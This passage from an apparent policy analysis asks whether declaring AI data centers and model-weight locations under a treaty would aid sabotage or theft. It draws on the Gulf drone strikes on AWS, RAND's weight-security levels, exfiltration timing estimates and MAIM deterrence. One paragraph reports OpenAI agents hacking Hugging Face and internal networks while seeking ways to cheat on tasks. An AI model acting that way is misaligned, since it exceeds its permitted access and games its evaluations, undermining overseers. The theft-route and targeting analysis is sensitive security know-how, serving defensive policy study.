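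It is harder to judge how much a declaration would reveal about an underground data center. Satellites might have detected the excavation, the power lines and the vents for waste heat, so a rival might already know that the site exists without knowing its purpose. From a declaration, the rival would learn that the tunnel contained AI chips rather than a command post or an ammunition store, and how many chips there were.

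Even at a well-known campus, outsiders may not know who uses each building. Suppose a campus has four similar halls, each rented to a different developer. Someone who wants to steal or disrupt one developer's model has a one-in-four chance of choosing the right hall. If the declaration names the tenant of each hall, the attacker would know which one to target. Tenants can also move without construction visible to satellites, so regular updates would keep an attacker's information current. A treaty that limited only total computing power could avoid these risks by leaving tenants out of the declaration.

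The location of a model's weights would often be the most revealing entry. A backup copy needs so little power and space that neither photographs of the building nor records of chip sales would reveal it, and the developer has no reason to advertise it. If the treaty required developers to keep a model in only a few places, anyone planning a theft would know from the list that those were the only places worth targeting.

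Notices about moving chips would also reveal planned transfers, which satellites are unlikely to show in advance. Under the draft, a state would announce a transfer two weeks ahead, and for international shipments both countries would also agree on the route with the agency. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, a truck carrying 1,000 H100s would hold about $31 million worth of chips. Until the truck arrived, information about its route could help a thief or saboteur more than the address of either data center, but after that it would lose most of its value. START required advance notice when some missiles left their factories, although missiles would have been much harder to steal and use than chips.

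A complete list can give a rival new information even if the rival already knows every address on it. Suppose a rival has found 12 of a country's large data centers and suspects there are others. If the country declares only those 12, the rival now has reason to think that an attack on them would leave no large site working. How much it learns depends on whether it believes the list. Inspections and chip records that convinced the rival that the country was complying would also convince it that the list was complete.

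## Whether declaring a data center makes sabotage easier

An AI data center, declared or not, has few of the protections that help declared missiles survive. How much declaring it would add to the risk depends on whether the owner has more to fear from open military attack or from covert sabotage.

### Data centers compared with strategic weapons

| | Missile in a silo | Missile on a truck | Submarine | AI data center |
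|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it move? | No | Yes | Yes | No, though some of its work can |
| Can it withstand a hit? | Yes, unless the hit is very close | No | No | Not well, unless the owner hardened it |
| Can the owner hide it? | No | Yes, in the field | Yes, at sea | Not if it is large |
| What does losing one cost? | One missile and its warheads | One missile and its warheads | Dozens of warheads | A share of the country's computing power, which may be very large |

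The missile silo is the closest match to a data center, but silos are reinforced shafts, while most data centers are ordinary industrial buildings full of electronics. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Amazon's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

An owner could put a data center in a bunker, but the computers inside would still need electricity, cooling and network links from outside. Operators keep backups for all three. These usually keep the data center running through a breakdown or a storm, but are less likely to do so if an attack damages several systems at once.

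Operators can sometimes move a data center's work to another site. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), Oracle executive Cormac Watters said that customers in the Gulf now ask about a "digital embassy", an arrangement that lets a government or company move its computing to another country while keeping legal control of its data. Moving a large training run would be harder because it needs thousands of free chips with fast connections between them, and in 2026 few operators have that many to spare.

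A government might consider hiding a data center under water, as it does submarines. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether anyone could carry out a training run there on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. They found that power and cooling were manageable, but that connecting the chips and giving technicians access would be very difficult. Only a rich state that cared more about concealment than efficiency would attempt it. They think such a state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the data center as another kind of industrial site.

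### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after a regional war began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

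The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers with their own power and cooling, so a region can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. According to AP, AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometers of each other, which is far enough apart to protect against most accidents but not against a military campaign.

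The damage to the computers may have been fairly small. The Czech report *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, from Centrum.cz, describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. The document listed 14 server racks out of service and five others affected at the worst-damaged site in the Emirates, along with structural damage, flooding and a loss of cooling. It also recorded an indirect hit on another building, although AWS said publicly that drones had struck two sites directly. If the rack counts are right, most of the disruption came from damage to the building and its supporting systems.

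Further attacks interrupted the repairs. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and a fire broke out at a site there on 1 April. At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take several more months. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The Bahrain region was also offline. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they had managed to copy. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026).

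No treaty had required anyone to declare these sites. The public knew AWS had data centers in both countries, because it had opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati region in 2022. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centers it operates, and it is unclear how Iran found the ones it hit. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such facilities are too big to hide easily. Iran hit the sites without a declaration, but the case does not show how much effort one would have saved it.

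Some operators still think secrecy helps. Watters said Oracle was opening more data centers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia but was "reluctant to explain where they all are", because it did not want "bad actors" to find out. His caution may be sensible for smaller sites and for space that Oracle rents in other companies' buildings, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy helps protect very large AI campuses.

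### The foiled attack in Virginia

In January 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texan, told an acquaintance that he planned to blow up an Amazon data center. The acquaintance was a confidential source for investigators, who arrested Pendley on 8 April after an undercover FBI employee gave him fake explosives. He pleaded guilty in June and later received a ten-year sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. The plot did no damage to the site, which was in Virginia.

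Pendley had sent the source a list of possible targets and shown him a hand-drawn map of the one he chose. He had no access to government declarations, so he probably found the locations from public information, though the Justice Department did not explain how. He also greatly overestimated the effect of an attack, which he hoped would "kill off about 70% of the internet". A published list of sites and their capacities might have corrected that mistake, but it might also have directed him to a more important building.

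In Virginia and in the Gulf, the attackers cared about who used the computers. Pendley believed the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the servers he had chosen. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. AWS declined to comment on this claim. An Air Force contractor said classified military work stayed inside the United States, although other data belonging to contractors might have been in the Gulf.

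Iran has continued to choose its targets by company. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology firms and the Emirati firm G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. For an attacker who chooses targets this way, a declaration naming each site's users could be more useful than the address. It might also protect some buildings by convincing the attacker that they are used only for civilian work.

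### Open attack and covert sabotage

A government planning an open attack on a large campus can usually learn its location and rough importance from satellite images and public records. Because bombs and missiles damage a wide area, the attacker may not need to know which hall contains the chips. Declaring the address would therefore add little to the danger, unless the data center were small or disguised as something else.

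Covert sabotage depends more on knowing a data center's interior. A saboteur trying to interfere with one project without the owner noticing may need to know which hall it uses, which companies maintain the equipment and who can enter. A list of tenants or a diagram of the interior could provide some of this information that satellites could not.

Inspectors would learn still more. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require continuous monitoring at every declared site, rather than the occasional visits made under New START. The monitoring could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors measuring power, heat and network traffic, and devices attached to the chips. This would bring outsiders and their equipment into the building every day. A government that had secretly recruited an inspector or altered a device could gain opportunities for sabotage that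 a list of addresses would not provide.

Covert sabotage is also harder to deter. After an air raid, the victim usually knows whom to blame and can retaliate. If a training run fails, the cause might be an intruder, a faulty part or a mistake in the code, and an owner who finds signs of interference may still not know who was responsible. A government that would not bomb a rival's data center might therefore be willing to sabotage it secretly.

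A rival could disrupt a data center without entering it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns of cyberattacks, interference with satellites and weaknesses in the supply chain. It also suggests that a rival could spread propaganda to increase local opposition to data centers and to the electricity and water projects that serve them. A confidential declaration would hardly help the rival do this, because residents already know about the project. A public declaration that included planned sites might help, because the rival would know where to start before construction began.

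### How much one site matters

Suppose two states have the same total computing capacity. The first divides it equally among ten sites, so it would lose 10 percent of its capacity if one were destroyed. The second has 60 percent at one campus and the rest at smaller sites. An attacker would need to destroy six of the first state's sites to do as much damage as destroying the second state's campus.

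Spreading capacity across many sites makes a very large loss less likely, but it does not reduce the average loss if every site is equally likely to be destroyed. If each site has a 20 percent chance of being destroyed, both states lose 20 percent of their capacity on average. But the state with the dominant campus has a 20 percent chance of losing at least 60 percent of its capacity. For the state with ten equal sites, that chance is about 0.6 percent if the attacks succeed or fail independently.

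That condition may not hold. The strikes in the Gulf disabled two zones in one region at almost the same time. Ten sites within range of the same drones are safer than one, but less safe than ten sites spread across a continent. And if a developer uses all ten for a single training run, losing one could stop the whole run until engineers rearrange the work.

The time a developer loses depends on how much capacity remains. Suppose a training run would take 100 days on all of a state's chips. If the state loses 10 percent of them and cannot replace them, the run takes 100 / 0.9, or about 111 days. If it loses 60 percent, the run takes 100 / 0.4, or 250 days. A state loses less time if it can take chips from less urgent work, and a developer with a saved copy of the partly trained model does not have to start again.

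A treaty could make this problem worse by encouraging states to concentrate their chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that moving chips into fewer facilities would make verification easier. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely. The *Tentative Draft* would let the international agency order a state to consolidate its chips. If a state merged ten equal sites into four, each would hold 25 percent of its capacity instead of 10. Merging the sites could increase the damage from sabotage far more than declaring the original ten addresses would.

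The strikes may lead governments to disperse their data centers. The Emirates is considering a revised plan for its 5-gigawatt AI campus that would spread the data centers across the country, EnterpriseAM reports, citing Reuters. That would make each site a less valuable target and give inspectors more sites to visit.

### Whether a rival would have reason to strike first

Vulnerable missiles can tempt a rival to strike first, because a country that lost nearly all its nuclear weapons could not retaliate. Destroying a country's data centers would leave its missiles and submarines intact. A nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate, perhaps by bombing the attacker's own data centers, so the attacker could not expect to avoid retaliation by striking first.

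This would change if armed forces came to depend on AI. *AI Sovereignty* argues that data centers that train and run military systems could become targets, as airfields and silos were in the Cold War. If a country needed those data centers to detect an attack or command its forces, destroying them could weaken its ability to respond. The country could reduce that danger by keeping its nuclear command independent of them.

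A rival might still attack to gain time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared being overtaken. A government might accept a serious risk to delay a rival by several months if it believed the rival was close to building an AI that would let the rival dominate everyone else. Its incentive to attack would grow as the rival's project neared completion, because attacking too late would achieve nothing.

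Declaring locations would do little to create or remove this motive. Declaring capacity might do more, because the figures would show how fast a rival's capacity was growing. Evidence that the rival was staying within an agreed limit could calm a government that had assumed the worst, but evidence of an unexpected lead could cause alarm.

### The argument that vulnerability is useful

Some writers think AI projects should remain vulnerable to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can stop any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

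Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument starts with superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. A state that alone controlled such a system could threaten its rivals' survival, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, first by covertly interfering with training and, if that failed, by destroying equipment. Expecting this, no state would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this situation is already emerging and could be stable if states take care to maintain it.

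On this view, a declaration that helps a rival find a data center may be an advantage. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 rested on similar reasoning. It limited each side to two missile defense sites, later reduced to one, because a country with a good defense might have been more willing to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests studying a ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines. It also suggests that tracking the location of every AI chip would make a secret project less likely. It argues that without such agreements, countries might not trust each other enough for the threat of sabotage to work.

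Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the main objections, using the example of China threatening an American project. China might hold back because an attack on American territory could start a war between nuclear powers, or because it expects to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the model weights. No obvious event would mark the moment to attack, so the United States could expand its project a little at a time without provoking a response. The United States might also carry on despite attacks, by building underground or spreading its training across many sites.

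Defenders of deterrence have answers to some of these objections. They argue that an uncertain threshold can still discourage a government from going too far, and that China could begin with small acts of sabotage that showed where its limits were. They also argue that moving AI development underground would take years, during which China could catch up. These arguments are weaker against the fear of war, because gradual escalation works only if both governments know when to stop.

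Delaney puts the chance that China would expect a superintelligent AI under American control to disempower it at about 70 percent. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The result is a personal judgment, but it shows how a threat can seem plausible at each step and still be unlikely to work as a whole.

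AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also objects that governments would need to observe each other's progress toward superintelligence, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and his coauthors acknowledge. Declaring data centers would only partly solve the problem. A rival could use the list to see what to attack and how quickly the other side was adding chips, but a better training method could improve a model without changing the list.

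*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore lists some unusual measures for anyone who favors deterrence by sabotage, including building data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker cybersecurity would also expose the model weights to theft, including by groups with no interest in preserving the balance between states.

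### Enforcing a treaty by attacking violators

The draft treaty would turn a general threat of sabotage into a way of enforcing rules. It allows "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a government must try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before it attacks. The attacker must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. Other members may not retaliate against an attack that meets these requirements.

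The draft treaty deals with some of the criticisms of MAIM. Its limit on training gives governments a clearer threshold than a fear of being overtaken, and inspections would help them see whether a rival had crossed it. But the risk of war that Delaney describes would remain. A government that had lost its largest data center might deny that it had broken the treaty and strike back, whatever the text required. The Executive Council would review each attack, but members could attack without its prior approval. A rival could therefore attack declared sites on mistaken or invented evidence.

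A state could not escape this risk by leaving the treaty either. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, under international supervision, disable its larger groups of AI chips or hand them over. After it left, other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, and they might know every address it had declared.

The declared list would be of limited use against a government that cheated secretly, because it would probably do its banned work at an undeclared site. The list would be most useful if a government expelled the inspectors and started a prohibited training run on its declared chips. Moving tens of thousands of chips to a new site would take time, and the other members would know where the chips were until they were moved.

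## Whether declaring a location makes model weights easier to steal

A government that learns where a rival bases a missile can try to destroy it, but the location does not help the government build a copy. To get one, it would have to steal the missile, which the owner would notice, or steal the design and manufacture it. The START treaties therefore offer almost no evidence about theft.

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would have to know its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent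 for about 750 words of text.

Stealing model weights means copying them, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Even an owner who notices cannot get the copy back or control what the thief does with it. Developers that run models on their own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" for models whose weights are public. The same would be true of stolen weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and pass the altered model to others. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

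A stolen model loses some of its value as the owner trains better ones, because stealing it does not give the thief the ability to improve it at the same pace. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous after its owner had replaced it.

### How quickly a copy can travel

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, another name for its weights, and each takes up 2 bytes. The whole model fills

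2 × 10¹² × 2 = 4 × 10¹² bytes, or 4 terabytes

A byte is 8 bits, so this is 3.2 × 10¹³ bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second would move it in

3.2 × 10¹³ / 10¹⁰ = 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes

| Speed of the link | Time to copy 4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 37 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 8.9 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 53 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 5.3 minutes |

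A thief might have to copy the weights more slowly than the link allows, because a sudden increase in outgoing data could alert the owner. Even so, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time needed to secretly copy out the weights at "minutes and hours" unless the developer adds further defenses.

The owner can move the weights just as fast, so a model can survive the loss of the building that holds it. Amazon could not recover data stored only in one of its damaged zones in the United Arab Emirates, but customers with copies elsewhere kept working. A developer with a second copy of its weights elsewhere would lose computing power in such an attack but keep the model.

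A declared storage location can also be out of date within hours. New START usually gave each side five days to report a change, and the draft AI treaty would let 90 days pass between updates to its register. A developer could send its weights to another continent many times in either period. Unlike a missile, weights sent elsewhere also remain at the old site until someone deletes them, so an old declaration could still lead a thief to a copy that the owner had forgotten.

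Extra copies protect a model against sabotage but expose it to theft. Suppose each building that holds a copy has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed and a 5 percent chance of being robbed, and the chances are independent. With one copy, the developer has a 10 percent chance of losing the model and a 5 percent chance of having it stolen. With three, the chance of losing every copy falls to 0.1 percent, while the chance that a thief gets at least one rises to

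1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent

A thief needs only one copy of a model, so having many copies does not protect it from theft in the way that having many missiles protects a country from an attacker, who must destroy nearly all of them.

### When a declaration would help a thief

For a declaration to make theft much more likely, three things have to be true:

1. The thief needs to know where the weights are.
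2. The thief does not know already.
3. This ignorance is the main thing preventing the theft.

RAND's report lists ways a thief might obtain a model's weights, which helps test the first premise. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 routes in nine categories. Attackers have used most of these routes successfully against real computer systems, though not necessarily against AI developers. The table groups the categories and adds an estimate, not made by RAND, of how much knowing a location would help a thief.

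| RAND's categories | Routes | How much a location would help |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code, misusing login details, and defeating or bypassing access controls | 15 | Usually little |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | Little |
| Eavesdropping and other difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Often a lot, since the thief may need to be nearby |
| Physical access | 7 | A lot |
| Suppliers | 3 | Some, in choosing a supplier |
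| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Some, in choosing a person |

Seven of the 38 routes for stealing model weights, or 18 percent, involve physical access. Another three may require the thief to be nearby, which brings the share to 26 percent. For 20 routes, slightly more than half, the thief mainly needs a way into the developer's network or a way to use the model remotely. A company that sells access to its model over the internet has to keep the model connected to a network, and an attacker doesn't need to know the data center's location to attack that network.

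These percentages are not probabilities, because one route could account for most successful thefts and a real operation might combine several. The experts also agreed much less about the 18 routes for which a location would help than about ordinary digital attacks, so the estimate of how much a declaration matters is least certain for those 18. Their views varied widely on eavesdropping, physical access, attacks through suppliers and human spying, partly because fewer attackers use these methods and academics seldom study them.

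Many potential thieves would gain little from a declared location. Other governments can usually find the largest campuses from satellite images and public records. A dishonest employee at a data center already knows where it is. Hackers who get inside a developer's network may be able to identify the servers that hold the weights without learning which city those servers are in.

Declaring a location is more likely to help a thief if the site is an unmarked building that holds a spare copy of the weights. RAND lists less secure extra copies as one route to theft and warns that a thief could use one even if the developer's security were otherwise comprehensive. A treaty that required the owner to declare every copy might reveal that weak point, but it might also lead the owner to find and delete the copy before submitting the declaration.

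### How well developers protect their weights

If good security would stop a thief who knew the address, then a secret address is not the main obstacle to theft. RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for easy targets |
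| SL3 | Organized criminals and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Its summaries of the measures at each level include guards, searches, visitor logs and limits on who can use the weights, but not keeping the building's address secret. The closest measure, at SL4, is that the developer treats details of its security system as sensitive.

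In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met even SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since the companies do not publish their levels.

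According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the security standard Anthropic used in 2025 was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own staff. It covered state hackers only when they used broad methods not aimed at a particular target, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. The standard therefore did not cover a rival government that designed an operation to steal one company's model, although such a government is the thief most likely to receive a treaty declaration.

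Later work gives little reason to think developers have solved the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that protection varies among companies and may not stop sophisticated attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on RAND's highest security level and cites American government rules for secure rooms and for signals that leak from electronic equipment. Two months after the standard was published, *AI Security Priorities* still described protecting weights from the most capable attackers as "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

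Strong states may therefore be able to steal many models with or without a declaration. Hiding the building does little to protect the weights if the developer's network is weak, and an address alone does not get a thief inside if both the network and the building are well protected. The third premise is most plausible for a copy of the weights that has little protection beyond its location being secret, such as a drive in an ordinary office.

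An example shows how the second and third premises interact. Suppose knowing where a model's weights are would raise a rival's chance of stealing them each year from 4 percent to 8 percent, counting only routes for which the location is useful. If the chance that the rival already knows the location is again 99 percent for a famous campus and 5 percent for a hidden backup, a declaration adds 0.04 percentage points to the yearly risk for the campus and 3.8 for the backup.

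### Known thefts and intrusions

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, so they presumably do not count the Meta and Mistral leaks as thefts. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to disclose any known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts were publicly known.

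This record is weak evidence that thefts are rare. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said most major state operations they knew of had never become public.

Thefts of other AI secrets suggest that thieves often do not need a list of buildings. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An employee in his position would already have had access to the company.

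Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. Three American security agencies warned on 8 September 2026 that six Chinese AI companies had been doing this since at least late 2024, extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) through millions of interactions with American models, MeriTalk reports. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report concluding that much of China's apparent progress in AI depended on capabilities extracted from American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that models built this way might not keep up as methods of detecting distillation improved, Axios reported. Stolen weights would be more valuable, because the thief would have the original model and could run it without the owner's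 cooperation.

AI agents have also broken into networks. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes separate attacks by OpenAI agents on the company's own internal networks. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on their tasks and are not known to have sought model weights, but they reached these systems remotely.

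### How a location could help a spy choose targets

Knowing the location may help a thief who does not strictly need it. A state intelligence service can try to recruit people, compromise suppliers and eavesdrop from nearby, but it has to decide where to begin. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and contractors at 25 sites, and only two of the sites, with 400 workers between them, hold its best model. A declaration naming those two would cut the list of people to investigate by 92 percent.

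The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a major danger. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also found human spying highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability, from amateurs to the most capable states. However, that study covered the theft of techniques for building AI, which are easier to carry away than weights because a researcher can explain a technique from memory. To steal 4 terabytes of weights, a recruited insider would need access to them and a way to get a copy out.

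A data center's address would not show who can read the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted developers to limit that access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a strict limit unnecessary or impractical. The people with access might work at the company's headquarters, far from the data center, and a spy could look for them through job advertisements, research papers and professional networking sites. Many technicians who can enter the data center may not have permission to read the weights, although some could help an intruder reach the equipment.

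Knowing a site's address would help a spy identify its suppliers, because the firms that repair the cooling equipment, clean the building or provide guards often work locally. RAND's requirements for SL3 cover the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. A spy could also use nearby property for eavesdropping. A rival could probably already identify many of the suppliers and neighbors of a well-known campus, so a declaration would help it more with an unmarked building.

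When RAND analyzes theft by states, it mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy the weights in secret. But it warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations on their soil. If an American company kept weights in a third country, a declaration could show Beijing which government might be able to give it access. This could matter even if the building were hard to enter.

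A list of the few places that hold a model's weights would be especially useful to a thief. A treaty might ask for such a list because monitoring every running copy is easier when there are few of them. RAND also advises developers to keep their weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, because developers cannot protect copies they have lost track of. Suppose a rival has enough people and money for 20 serious attempts, and 40 sites seem equally likely to hold the weights. If only two actually do, the rival would on average direct one attempt at a site that holds them. With the list, it could direct all 20 at those two sites. The owner could concentrate its guards and experts there too, but it could do that without declaring the sites.

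Inspection equipment could help a thief or a saboteur more than a list of addresses would. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept data passing between AI chips, and warn that verification could expose sensitive information if it is not restrained enough.

Knowing the location may become more important as developers improve their digital security. At SL5, RAND would have developers keep all weights that are not serving users on a network with no connection to the outside world. A thief could no longer reach those copies over the internet and would have to get a person or a device close to them. In the earlier example, suppose the rival also has a 6 percent chance of stealing the weights by remote attacks alone, in addition to its 4 percent chance by routes where knowing the location helps. Ignoring the small overlap, the total is 10 percent, and revealing an unknown location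 raises it to 14 percent. If isolation cuts the remote chance to 0.5 percent, the total falls to 4.5 percent, and revealing the location raises it to 8.5 percent. The declaration would then nearly double the risk, although the weights would still be safer than they were before the developer isolated them.

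## Declaring fewer details, later or in sealed form

To protect sites that a rival would struggle to find, a treaty could let states declare fewer details about them, or declare the details later. Cold War negotiators used or considered several such methods, and researchers have since added one based on cryptography. Most of these methods also make cheating harder to detect.

### Fewer readers and rougher coordinates

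The START parties kept each other's coordinates from the public and rounded silo coordinates to the nearest minute of arc. Restricting who can read the list does not weaken verification, because the state doing the checking still receives all of it. The restriction helps protect both data centers and weight-storage sites, but only from people outside the treaty.

Rounding coordinates to the nearest minute does almost nothing to hide a large data center. At 48 degrees north, a square one minute on each side covers only about 2.3 square kilometers, so it is unlikely to contain two 100,000-chip campuses. Anyone with a satellite image of the square could pick out the right building.

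Much coarser rounding would not help either. Suppose a country of 9 million square kilometers has 50 such campuses spread evenly, or one for every 180,000 square kilometers. To leave a rival with ten candidates, an entry would have to cover 1.8 million square kilometers, a fifth of the country. The rival could already have photographed all 50, so the entry would hide only which campus it referred to. Inspectors would still need the exact address before they could visit.

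A backup drive in an ordinary office is harder to locate, because nothing on the roof distinguishes the building. If the same square lies in a dense city and contains 2,000 buildings, rounding leaves a thief with a long search. But if only one of them belongs to the developer or to a company that stores data, the thief can guess where the drive is.

### Declaring a total and hiding the positions

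Around 1980 the United States planned to let the Soviet Union count its new MX missiles without learning where they were. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the version the Carter administration chose. The Air Force would build 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah, in 200 clusters of 23. Each cluster would have one missile and 22 decoys, and a truck would move them among shelters about a mile apart. The Soviet Union could see every shelter but would not know which ones held missiles, so it would have to attack all 4,600 to be sure of hitting all 200.

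The decoys had to match the missiles in every way a sensor might detect. For example, OTA said a decoy could include enough of the right metal to fool a metal detector. It warned that doubts might remain even after testing, and that if Soviet satellites found a single reliable difference, all the missiles would be exposed at once.

Hiding the missiles made it harder to prove that there were only 200, so the designers controlled how missiles entered the system. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes the checks. Crews would assemble the missiles and launchers in a separate area where satellites could watch. The loaded transporter was about 200 feet long and weighed 1.6 million pounds, so it would travel to the clusters on a special road. Barriers would close off each cluster, and moving a barrier would leave visible traces.

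Each shelter would also have two view ports in its roof, buried under five feet of earth. At least once a year, crews would uncover them so that satellites could look inside. Crews could then move the missile again, so the Soviet Union would have an accurate count but an outdated location. The Air Force estimated that the added features, including the barriers and ports, would cost about $1 billion. GAO doubted that the ports were necessary because it thought the controlled assembly was enough to prevent undetected extra missiles. The ports were partly meant to set a precedent for any mobile missiles the Soviet Union might build.

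The plan's main weakness was that the Soviet Union could add warheads. OTA assumed that 85 percent of them would reach their targets. If the attacker has fewer warheads than there are shelters, the expected number of surviving missiles is

missiles × (1 − 0.85 × warheads / shelters)

The table applies this to OTA's projections and includes OTA's estimates of what each system would cost to build and run. The second row assumes that the attacker sends a second warhead to as many shelters as it can and that failures are independent.

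| Soviet warheads aimed at MX | Shelters | Missiles | Missiles expected to survive | Cost in 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | 100 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 | 4,600 | 200 | 17 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 | 8,250 | 360 | 100 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 | 12,500 | 550 | 101 | $82.6 billion |

OTA thought the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available for such an attack by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. The shelter plan therefore depended on a treaty limiting Soviet warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed one, SALT II, in 1979, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it.

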